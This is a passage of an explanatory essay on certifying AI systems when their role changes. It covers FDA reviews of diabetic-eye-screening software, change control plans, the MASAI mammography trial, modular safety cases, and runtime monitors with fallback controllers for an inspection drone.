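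The researchers had complete results for 819 participants. IDx-DR detected more than mild disease in 173 of the 198 who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5 per cent. These observed figures come from the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The published paper uses a statistical model to estimate a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, with the specificity corrected for the deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients partway through the trial. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it.

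An almost identical version had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the trial's tougher comparison, since its graders saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did, and partly to photographs taken by novices. The laboratory figure would therefore have been a poor predictor of the software's sensitivity in the clinic.

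The share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, about a quarter of the participants had the disease, and 173 of the 238 positive results, or 73 per cent, were correct. If a clinic tested 1,000 people of whom only 20 had the disease, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would find about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 103 of the other 980. Only about one positive result in seven would be correct.

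### A new version and a new camera

The company later took a new version of the software through a 510(k). According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested the new version on data from 850 participants in the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7 per cent, against 87.4 for the old version, and specificity was 90.1 per cent, against 89.5. Reusing the original trial's data made sense because the patients, camera and purpose had not changed.

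Changing the camera took much more work. Handheld cameras are cheaper and easier to use, but the model the company chose captures less of the retina, and with lower contrast. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues adapted the software and ran a new trial with 626 people (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, 2024). Sensitivity per patient was 81.5 per cent and specificity 82.2 per cent. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Expert graders looking at the same photographs also missed all 14, mainly because the damage lay outside the picture.

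Despite its lower sensitivity, the handheld version would find more cases overall if it reached at least 7 per cent more patients (87.2 / 81.5 = 1.07). Abràmoff and colleagues expect it to reach far more than that, because clinics already own thousands of these cameras. That is a good argument for the new role, but it depends on the 81.5 per cent figure, which had to come from the new trial. AEYE Health, a rival company, also had to get a separate clearance for a handheld camera when its software was already on sale with a tabletop one. Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* reports that the clearance was based on two prospective studies.

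### Agreeing changes in advance

Manufacturers of machine-learning devices want to retrain them often, and filing a new submission each time would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let them agree on certain changes with FDA beforehand in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts that the 2024 guidance of the same title set out in detail.

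One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when it detects that one is becoming unstable. The manufacturer might want to reduce false alarms.

1. It writes a description of modifications. This lists each planned change and the reason for it, and explains whether the software will update itself, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
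2. It writes a modification protocol, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update. If the device now detects 92 per cent of episodes, the pass mark might be significantly fewer false alarms with sensitivity no more than two points lower.
3. It writes an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with the risks. One risk here is that a quieter alarm misses patients who deteriorate slowly.
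4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device itself.
5. The manufacturer later retrains the software and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and releases it without asking the FDA again.

The manufacturer has to follow the protocol exactly. In another FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator-setting software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company then needs a new submission, even though the FDA had already accepted the retraining.

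The law requires every change made under a plan to keep the device within its existing intended use. The FDA also advises against most changes to the indications, because the agency finds it hard to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. It allows a few exceptions, such as adding a compatible device or component.

The intensive care example shows why this limit makes sense. After retraining, the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The plan's tests and pass marks covered only detection, so they cannot support the new claim, and the FDA requires a new submission. Before prediction could be tested, someone would have to decide how early a useful warning must come, and whether an alarm was false if nurses acted on it and the patient stayed well.

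It reaches the same conclusion when the user changes. One example is software that analyses skin lesions for primary care providers. If its plan allows for additional smartphones, the manufacturer can add phones whose cameras meet the minimum specifications. But a version that patients use themselves, which would tell them when to see a dermatologist, needs a new submission even if it analyses the same moles with the same phone, because it introduces many risks that the plan did not address.

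Even a change within the intended use needs a new submission if it is significant and not covered by a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current version of the guidance still explains when a change requires one. By law, a competitor claiming equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small updates could shift the standard without any official having reviewed the result.

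The plans work well for retraining a device to do its existing task better. As with ETOPS, the rules for twin-engine flights, the regulator and the applicant know what evidence will be enough before anyone collects it. They rarely know this when a device is meant for a new role.

### When a device hands control back

Some medical devices change mode by themselves. A physiologic closed-loop device takes measurements from the patient's body and adjusts the treatment without waiting for a clinician. In its 2023 guidance on these devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to design and test both the automatic mode and the changes between automatic and manual operation. It also asks for a fallback mode that the device can enter safely when a sensor fails or the automatic control can no longer be trusted. Users have to notice the change and know what to do next, so the FDA treats overreliance and loss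 of skill as hazards.

In 2016, for example, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that uses a glucose sensor to adjust the background flow of insulin every five minutes. The user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal. If the pump loses the sensor signal, it can deliver insulin at a fixed rate, based on the user's past needs, for up to 90 minutes. After that it returns to manual mode and uses the rates that the user or doctor programmed earlier.

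Each of those modes needs its own evidence. The fixed rate is safe because it is modest and used only briefly, but that does not make it safe for a week. Manual mode can run indefinitely, but its programmed rates may be out of date if the patient's insulin needs have changed during months in automatic mode. People with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin, so stopping it altogether, though simpler, would be unsafe.

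The approval also limited who could use the pump. It first covered people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 or over, and in 2018, after further study, the FDA extended it to children aged seven and over. The FDA warned against use by children under seven or anyone who needed less than eight units of insulin a day, because the pump could not operate safely on less. Using automated insulin delivery for type 2 diabetes also required new evidence. The FDA cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 for adults with type 2 diabetes in 2024, after a 13-week trial in almost 300 of them.

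### What MASAI tested

Some of the best evidence for AI in cancer screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that tested one way of dividing work between AI and radiologists. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish screening mammogram. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on higher-risk mammograms, marks over suspicious areas. The researchers reported the screening figures first and published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

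| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the readers missed, would be at most 20 per cent more common with AI. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group passed. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces these cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, and there were 44 per cent fewer readings.

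The 80.5 per cent measures the program and the radiologists together, and none of these figures describes the AI reading alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, and radiologists decided which women to call back. A clinic that let the program clear women with low scores by itself would remove the person who might have caught its misses, as the drone's owner does by turning off supervision. People and AI together can also do worse than the AI alone, as happened in a trial of chatbots advising the public.

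The result doesn't transfer easily to the United States either. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, so there is no second reading to eliminate. An American clinic would need to know whether a radiologist reading alone does better with AI than without it, and MASAI did not make that comparison.

The FDA may soon consider the division of work more explicitly in its reviews. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) that would sort generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. These two scales roughly correspond to the operating mode and the stakes of the mission. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports both scales but recommends refining them. By November, the agency had received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according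 to RAPS's *GenAI*. The scales have had little testing on real cases, since the Congressional Research Service found no sign in 2026 that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device.

### Doctors may go beyond the label

An airline must stay within the limits in an aircraft's flight manual, but a doctor may lawfully use a device outside its label. BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* made this point in reporting the FDA's warning about stroke software. US law stops the FDA from interfering when practitioners use a legally marketed device to treat their own patients. The manufacturer generally may not promote off-label use, so the approval restricts the manufacturer much more than the practitioner.

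This freedom is useful because patients often differ from those in a trial, and a manufacturer may have little commercial reason to test a device on a small group. For example, the FDA used no data from children when it authorised IDx-DR, yet many children with diabetes miss their eye examinations. In the ACCESS trial, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises, 100 per cent of young people in the autonomous AI group completed screening, compared with 22 per cent of those referred to eye specialists.

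Accuracy in young people is less certain. In a 2021 study by Wolf and colleagues, an autonomous system tested on 310 people aged 5 to 21 had a specificity of 79 per cent, about ten points below the figure for adults in the IDx-DR trial. It detected six of the seven who had more than mild disease, but with so few cases its sensitivity could be anywhere from 42 to almost 100 per cent. The test may still be worthwhile for a child who would otherwise have no examination, but the data are too limited to justify telling a family that a negative result is as reliable as an adult's.

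Both were research studies, so they do not show how often doctors in ordinary practice use AI on kinds of patients it was not tested on. Few good counts exist. The FDA's letter about stroke software gave no figure for misuse, and hospitals do not have to report off-label use as such. Doctors may not know they are going beyond the evidence. Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 692 AI devices in 2024 and found that 82 per cent of the summaries did not report study participants' ages.

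Some medical software has no approved use because the FDA does not regulate every program that supports clinical decisions. Hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model, a warning tool built into patient records, without FDA clearance. The agency relaxed its approach further in January 2026. It will now choose not to enforce its rules for certain prediction software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). This saves developers time and money, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to agree on what the software is for.

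Insurance records could help count off-label patients, because a claim for an AI eye test can be matched with the patient's age. They would be much less useful for detecting a change of mode. If a tired radiologist stops looking closely at scans that the triage software has not flagged, the hospital still bills for the same scan and reading.

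## The case for reusing one safety argument across roles

Approving each role separately repeats a lot of work. The inspection drone has the same battery and airframe over a street as over a farm, and tests of battery capacity or airframe strength don't depend on whether a pilot is watching. Writing a new safety case for each of the drone's six roles would mean justifying the same battery six times. If an engineer later found a fault in the battery, all six documents would need correcting, and one might be missed. Some safety engineers therefore propose a single safety case, with shared parts for whatever stays the same and separate branches for whatever changes with the role.

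The main reason to reuse a safety argument is cost. *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* (Sljivo, 2018) notes that a safety case can often cost more to develop than the system itself. According to *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007), a group of avionics companies in Britain found that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertification depended on the size of the whole system. For many changes, recertification cost nearly as much as the original certification or more. The companies wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

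### Modules and contracts

The basic method comes from *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001), a University of York report on aircraft whose functions share computers. Engineers can arrange the software on such aircraft in so many ways that a safety case for every arrangement would cost too much. Kelly proposed dividing the case into modules, each with the claims, argument, evidence and context for one aspect of the system. Each module's interface lists what the module establishes, which evidence and context it uses, and what it needs from other modules. A contract records which claim in one module meets a need in another.

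A contract has the form "if these assumptions hold, this guarantee holds". Suppose the drone's battery stores 100 usable watt-hours. The battery module's contract could guarantee 25 minutes of flight if average power stays at or below 240 watts (100 Wh / 240 W = 25 minutes). The flight-planning module needs those 25 minutes, 20 for the job and 5 to return. The manufacturer can then switch to another make of battery without re-examining the flight-planning module, as long as the new battery meets the same contract.

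Kelly calls this a local change, because it stays within one module. A non-local change spreads to several modules, and an architectural change can affect most of the case. Removing the drone's pilot is close to an architectural change, because the modules for faults, lost radio links and collision avoidance may all rely on the pilot.

The contexts of the modules must also be compatible. In Kelly's example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C. Each argument may be sound, but together they cover only a system that runs at exactly 20°C. Kelly advises engineers to avoid narrow contexts where they can, as with a mains adaptor that works on anything from 110 to 250 volts. A broader context makes a module easier to reuse, but someone has to pay for the wider testing before knowing whether anyone will need it.

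### Parts developed before their use is known

Car makers face a version of this problem whenever they buy parts, because a supplier may sell the same part to several of them. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, lets the supplier develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a use for the part, builds the safety argument for that use, and gives the car maker the assumptions. The car maker must then show that the assumptions hold in the actual car. If they don't, someone must change the part, the car or the argument.

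Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, tried this with a satellite positioning unit. They matched it to a hypothetical motorway autopilot that drivers may switch on only on certified roads. A wrong position or a forged satellite signal could let the autopilot start on a road it was not designed for, so the contract between the unit and the car has to cover security as well as accuracy.

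Aviation authorities certify whole aircraft and engines, not software by itself, but avionics developers informally reused certification arguments from one aircraft to the next. Rushby mentions in *Modular Certification Research Activities* that the FAA was formalizing this practice in guidance, which it published in 2004 as an advisory circular on reusable software components. Under the circular, the developer of an operating system, for example, can have its evidence accepted in one project and claim full or partial credit for it in the next. The developer must pass on the component's limitations and assumptions, and the next applicant must check them against the new aircraft. This kind of check failed when Ariane 5 inherited code from Ariane 4.

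An operating system suits this kind of reuse because it does much the same job in every aircraft, allocating memory and processor time. The drone's crack detector suits it less well because its accuracy depends on what it is inspecting, which makes the evidence for it hard to separate from the mission.

### Product lines and conditional certificates

Manufacturers that know they will sell several variants can plan the safety case for all of them together. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly developed this approach, called a product-line safety case, at York. Engineers list the features that every product shares and those that vary, then mark the points in the argument where the differences matter. For the drone, the claim "a fault in flight is unlikely to hurt anyone" could have one branch for a supervising pilot and another for a parachute with automatic landing. Choosing a variant removes the branches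 that don't apply to it.

Sljivo similarly distinguishes contracts that are relevant to every system from contracts for particular systems. The battery's temperature limits would apply to every role, but a contract about the pilot's reaction time would apply only to supervised flight.

Engineers normally choose the variant before delivery, whereas the drone can change mode in the air. Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) postpone the choice until the system is running. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, for machines that connect in the field, such as a tractor and an implement from different manufacturers, because nobody can assess every pairing beforehand. A ConSert contains several guarantees, each with its own conditions, all of which engineers work out and check in advance. During operation, software checks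 which conditions hold and selects the best guarantee available.

A ConSert for the drone might look like this.

| Guarantee, best first | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Safe inspection with no pilot watching | Nobody within 50 metres, position error under 1 metre, parachute ready |
| Safe inspection under supervision | Pilot has confirmed their presence in the last 30 seconds, position error under 3 metres |
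| Safe return to base | Position error under 3 metres |
| Safe landing on the spot | None |

If someone walks to within 50 metres, the drone loses the top guarantee and may continue the inspection only if a pilot is present. The scheme relies on monitors that check the conditions correctly and on a last row whose guarantee holds without conditions. Landing on the spot comes close to that over empty farmland, but there may be no such guarantee over a crowded street. A ConSert can only select among roles for which engineers already have evidence, so it makes switching easier but does not reduce the work of approving a new role.

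### The York method

In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed method for building a safety case for an autonomous system. Their eight-stage method divides the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe if it leaves that context.

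1. Engineers define the operating context. They specify the autonomous capabilities (what the system does itself and what people do), the operational domain model (the conditions, much like an ODD) and the operating scenarios (how events may unfold).
2. They look for hazardous scenarios, each of which combines an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision by the system.
3. They write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to deal with those hazards.
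4. They turn the concept into safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. They justify the design decisions at each level.
6. They look for new failures that the design itself could introduce.
7. They show that the system stays safe outside its defined context.
8. They verify the requirements by testing, simulation or mathematical proof.

York also has a companion method, AMLAS, for components that use machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which cover the scope of the safety claim, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Both methods come with argument patterns, which are diagrams with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers can reuse the reasoning in a pattern, but the evidence still has to come from their own system. Paterson and colleagues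 warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, because a safety claim about a component depends on the system around it, its role in that system, the environment and the hazards. If the crack detector moved from pipes to building fronts, its diagram could keep the same structure, but the owner would need new images and new tests.

Stage 7 of SACE deals with a system leaving its defined context. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, bad weather blows a drone out to sea and it loses contact with its base. Its usual response might be to land, which could be wrong over water. Engineers have to describe what lies outside the domain, show that the system can recognise the boundary, and choose the least risky response, such as turning back or handing control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues expect such excursions to be short, so an owner could not use stage 7 to justify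 operating over the street for a working day.

The stage includes a generic transition model with four states, based on whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its domain, and twelve transitions between them. A switch from manual flight inside the domain to autonomous flight outside it should never happen. The model counts both supervised and unsupervised flight as autonomous, so the drone's state does not change when its owner stops supervising it over the farm. Engineers can record the pilot's duties in stage 1, but they would have to add whether flight is supervised to the transition model themselves.

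### Moving the drone to the street

Suppose the owner has a modular safety case for supervised flight over the farm. The owner next plans to inspect building fronts, first with a supervising pilot and then without one.

| Claim for supervised farm flight | Supervised street flight | Unsupervised street flight |
|---|---|---|
| The battery stores 100 usable watt-hours | Carries over | Carries over |
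| The battery lasts 25 minutes in flight | Needs new evidence, because gusts may push average power above 240 watts | Needs the same new evidence |
| The airframe withstands the gusts it will meet | Carries over if gusts between buildings are no stronger than those in the tests | Carries over on the same condition |
| If the radio link fails, the drone lands straight down without hurting anyone | Fails, because it assumes clear ground | Fails, because it assumes clear ground and a pilot nearby who can warn people |
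| A pilot recovers the drone after most faults | Needs a new trial, because the old one assumed more time to react | Fails, because it assumes a pilot |
| The list of hazards is complete | Fails, because it assumes farmland | Fails, because it assumes farmland and a pilot |

If hovering in gusts takes 300 watts, the battery lasts 20 minutes instead of 25, which leaves no time to get home after a 20-minute job. The contracts save the owner from testing the battery again. They show that the owner needs to measure average power, and a few flights beside an empty building might be enough.

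Link loss is a harder case. The landing software works as well as before, so tests showing that the drone lands within two metres of the right spot are still valid, but the claim that landing there is safe no longer holds. The owner could have the drone fly to a flat roof instead, but would then need evidence that it can find the roof without a radio link and that the roof is empty.

Most of the claims that carry over concern the drone's hardware. They help to establish *f*, the rate of serious faults, in the earlier formula for injuries per hour, *f* × (1 − *r*) × *h*. Moving to the street multiplied *h*, the chance that a falling drone injures someone, by 100. Removing the pilot reduced *r*, the share of faults from which a pilot recovers the drone, from 0.9 to zero. Together, these changes made the risk a thousand times higher, and the reused modules provide no evidence about either.

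### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A contract protects only against failures of the assumptions written into it. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, uses Concorde's tyres as an example. In normal use, the tyres carry the aircraft's weight on the runway and give off heat after the wheels retract, and an engineer would include both effects in the interface. In 2000, a tyre disintegrated during take-off and debris led to the rupture of a fuel tank in the wing. An interface based on normal operation would not have included that connection. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, because the only way to find such a hazard is to examine the tyres as part of the aircraft.

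The drone could have a similar problem even with carefully written contracts. Suppose the navigation module relies on the pilot to fly the drone home by radio if satellite positioning fails, and the radio module relies on satellite positioning to bring it home if the radio fails. Over the farm, satellite positioning and radio each fail on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, so both fail on one flight in a million. On the street, a tall building can block both signals. If half of the satellite failures there also cut the radio, both fail on at least one flight in 2,000. A reviewer who checked the modules separately might find nothing wrong with either.

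Even written assumptions can be hard to compare. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues from the avionics group and York, reports that showing the contexts of separate modules to be consistent can be "extremely problematic". Teams that work independently describe their contexts in different terms, so the descriptions almost never match directly. A restriction may also be buried deep inside a module. In the paper's example, one module contains a claim that the computer keeps its programs apart, but a note further down, which whoever writes the contract has to find, limits the claim to two of the computer's partitions.

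One defense of modular arguments relies on partitioning, which Rushby (2011) recommends in *Composing Safe Systems*. The computer's hardware and operating software prevent a faulty program from overwriting another's memory or blocking the network. This removes many unexpected connections between programs, but it doesn't prevent a building from blocking two radio signals at once.

Rushby also proposes that each module have separate guarantees for when other parts have failed. This would help with the drone, because the navigation module's developer would have to state what happens if the radio has failed too. Rushby grades the guarantees by severity so engineers can show that a minor failure in one module doesn't cause a worse one in the next.

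Computers can help find missing assumptions. Rushby studied a design in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. Starting with no assumptions, Rushby used a tool to search a model of this design for a case that gave a wrong answer, added an assumption that excluded the case, and repeated the search. This process produced four assumptions. One excluded a case in which the processors receive different wrong inputs but happen to produce the same output. Rushby thinks a simpler kind of model would probably have hidden this case, and found that a design change could eliminate it. The search covers only what is in the model, so searching a model of two processors can't reveal missing assumptions about surroundings such as buildings.

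The most convincing reply is to reuse the modules but repeat the search for hazards on the whole system in every new role, as stage 2 of SACE would require once the operating context changes. This deals with hazards like Concorde's tyres as well as any method can, though it gives up part of the saving. Defenders can also say that people who write a safety case from scratch miss hazards too, but those people at least have to think about every part, while someone who reuses a finished module has a reason not to look inside it.

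*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) adds a further check for self-driving vehicles by attaching measurable indicators to the claims, so that data from the road can reveal a false one. Some of these indicators, such as sensor faults, can give early warning, but others are crashes and deaths, which are recorded only after the harm has happened.

### What published applications have measured

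The avionics project that Fenn and colleagues described in 2007 offered the best opportunity to measure the savings, because it produced two safety cases for the same aircraft mission computer. With funding from the UK Ministry of Defence, the companies built a modular software safety case while the aircraft project built a conventional one. The companies concluded that the modular approach was feasible and expected it to save money on later changes, but they gave no figures comparing the two, and their method for handling changes was still under development. They also warned that the modular approach might never be worth the extra effort for a small system, which is a concern for the owner of an inspection drone.

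Thirteen years later, Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020), a team that included three of the same engineers, acknowledged in *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* that industry uptake "has been slow". Other applications have also concentrated on feasibility. Sljivo used examples such as a fuel-level estimator and a loading-arm controller, and Warg and Skoglund demonstrated their positioning unit on model cars.

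Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has also been used in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These uses show that engineers in different industries can follow the same method, but not that evidence for one role supports another.

A template can also miss a new role for the human. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that drive a car and accept instructions in ordinary language. A passenger could tell such a car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. Yu and colleagues argue that existing approaches to safety cases for self-driving cars do not address this kind of hazard. They wrote new patterns for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones, and applied them to SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator.

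Apparently nobody has published a measured comparison between reusing a safety case for a new role and building a fresh one. Two numbers would settle much of the argument about cost. Let *a* be the extra cost of making the first safety case modular, and *s* the cost of extending it to each later role, both as shares of the cost of one conventional case. For *n* roles, the modular approach is cheaper if

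(*n* − 1) × (1 − *s*) > *a*.

If modularity adds half to the cost of the first safety case (*a* = 0.5) and each later role costs 60 per cent as much as a new case (*s* = 0.6), the owner saves money from the third role onwards. If each later role costs 90 per cent as much, because most of the expense lies in new trials and hazard analysis, the owner only breaks even at the drone's sixth and last role. A full comparison would also have independent reviewers count the hazards each safety case missed.

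## The case for enforcing limits while the system runs

Approving each role separately and reusing a safety argument both require evidence that the AI behaves well in the new role. Such evidence is hard to get for a neural network and may be out of date after retraining. Engineers who favour runtime assurance try to do without most of it. They let the AI fly the drone but add a simple monitor and fallback, and ask the authority to certify those instead. If the monitor always takes control from the AI in time and the fallback always works, the drone stays within its limits however badly the AI behaves.

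The best evidence for enforcing limits while the system runs comes from fighter aircraft. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a recently installed system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. The unreliable controller in the 2016 case was a person, and Auto GCAS only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious.

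### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Most designs of this kind descend from Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha and other engineers described in 1998. A Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified controller, and a switch between them. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

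The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring it back to safety. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no brakes can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always recover, and design the system to switch before it leaves that set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to add a margin by shrinking the set by the furthest the system could move between two checks.

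The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard for drones, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), describes the parts, which would work like this on the inspection drone.

1. The AI proposes a command, such as "fly forward at ten metres per second". In the standard, the AI is a "complex function", and the other parts may not trust its output directly.
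2. An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency and passes on only what the other parts can rely on.
3. A safety monitor compares the drone's state with a trigger threshold. Engineers set this threshold inside the real limit, so that there is time to act.
4. If the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor tells a switch to replace the AI's command with the output of a recovery function.
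5. The recovery function brings the drone to a safe state, for instance by braking and hovering. The monitor may later give control back to the AI.

Certification is still not easy, because the four trusted parts need the same assurance level as the job they protect. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain that if the AI's job would have required the highest level, so do the monitor, the switch and the fallback. These parts take less work to certify because they are smaller. Ancel (2022), describing NASA's work on small drones, says the monitor should be independent of the autopilot, less complex and less likely to fail.

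The standard also lets developers upgrade the AI after certification with little or no change to the approval, which may be the main attraction for a company that retrains its model every month. Hobbs and colleagues caution that developers still need some confidence in a controller to begin with, which runtime assurance should then increase.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirements further by replacing the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

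### How early the monitor must act

Let *t*<sub>d</sub> be the time the monitor takes to detect a problem, *t*<sub>s</sub> the time to switch, *t*<sub>r</sub> the time the fallback needs to make the system safe, and *T* the time left before harm if nothing changes. The fallback works only if

*t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>r</sub> < *T*.

Suppose the drone flies at speed *v* towards a wall at distance *d*, so that *T* = *d*/*v*. During detection and switching it covers *v*(*t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>). It then brakes at a steady rate *a*. Stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so braking covers *v*²/2*a*. The whole distance must be less than *d*:

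*v*(*t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*²/2*a* < *d*.

Dividing by *v* gives *t*<sub>d</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub> + *v*/2*a* < *d*/*v*. The recovery time counts as *v*/2*a*, half the time spent braking, because the drone averages half its initial speed while it brakes.

Suppose the drone flies at 10 metres per second and its sensor detects the wall at 20 metres, 2 seconds before impact. Detection takes 0.3 seconds and switching takes 0.1. The drone then tilts back about 22 degrees, which slows it at 4 metres per second squared, and it stops in 12.5 metres. It would cover that distance in 1.25 seconds at full speed, so recovery counts as 1.25 seconds. The total is 1.65 seconds, and the drone stops 3.5 metres from the wall. At 12 metres per second it would need 22.8 metres and would crash. The highest safe speed is about 11 metres per second. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*,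 which follows guidance from the German aviation authority, also adds a reaction term and a braking term to calculate how much space a drone needs.

Each number in this calculation can change with the role. A gust from behind that cut the braking rate to 2.5 metres per second squared would increase the stopping distance at 10 metres per second from 16.5 metres to 24. The sensor's range also depends on what is in front of it. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) therefore uses only the distance at which detection is guaranteed, and assumes that an unseen obstacle could be just beyond it.

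The best manoeuvre can change as well. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) calculates the time a drone needs to move sideways and stop as 2√(*R*/*a*), where *R* is the combined radius of drone and obstacle and *a* is the drone's sideways acceleration. If *R* is one metre, that takes one second, so the drone could sidestep a lone post on the farm while flying at about 14 metres per second, but it couldn't sidestep the front of a building.

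### Physical limits and unfamiliar inputs

Speed, height, distance and some ODD conditions, such as wind and daylight, are easy to monitor because sensors measure them directly. But a camera-based AI can fail within every listed limit because the images differ from those it was trained on. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify such inputs.

An input can be unfamiliar to an AI even when it is inside the operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples for a car designed for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the AI may have seen too few examples to learn it. The AI may also have failed to learn a sign that its training images covered properly. A monitor that checks only the country, the road and the weather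 would miss the last two cases.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the boundary from recorded conditions instead of an expert's list. Around each record they place a bell-shaped function that gives a new condition a score near 1 if it is close and near 0 if it is far away. If the scores are *α*<sub>1</sub>, *α*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the combined score is

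*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *α*<sub>2</sub>)…

A condition that scores 0.6 against one record, 0.5 against another and zero against the rest gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It counts as inside the ODD if 0.8 is at or above a threshold, which the engineers set using held-back records and a stated limit on how many genuine conditions the monitor may wrongly exclude. This makes the error rate explicit, which a hand-written ODD rarely does. The method still depends on what someone chose to record. If the farm data have no column for people below the drone, the score cannot fall when a crowd appears.

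### False stops and false alarms

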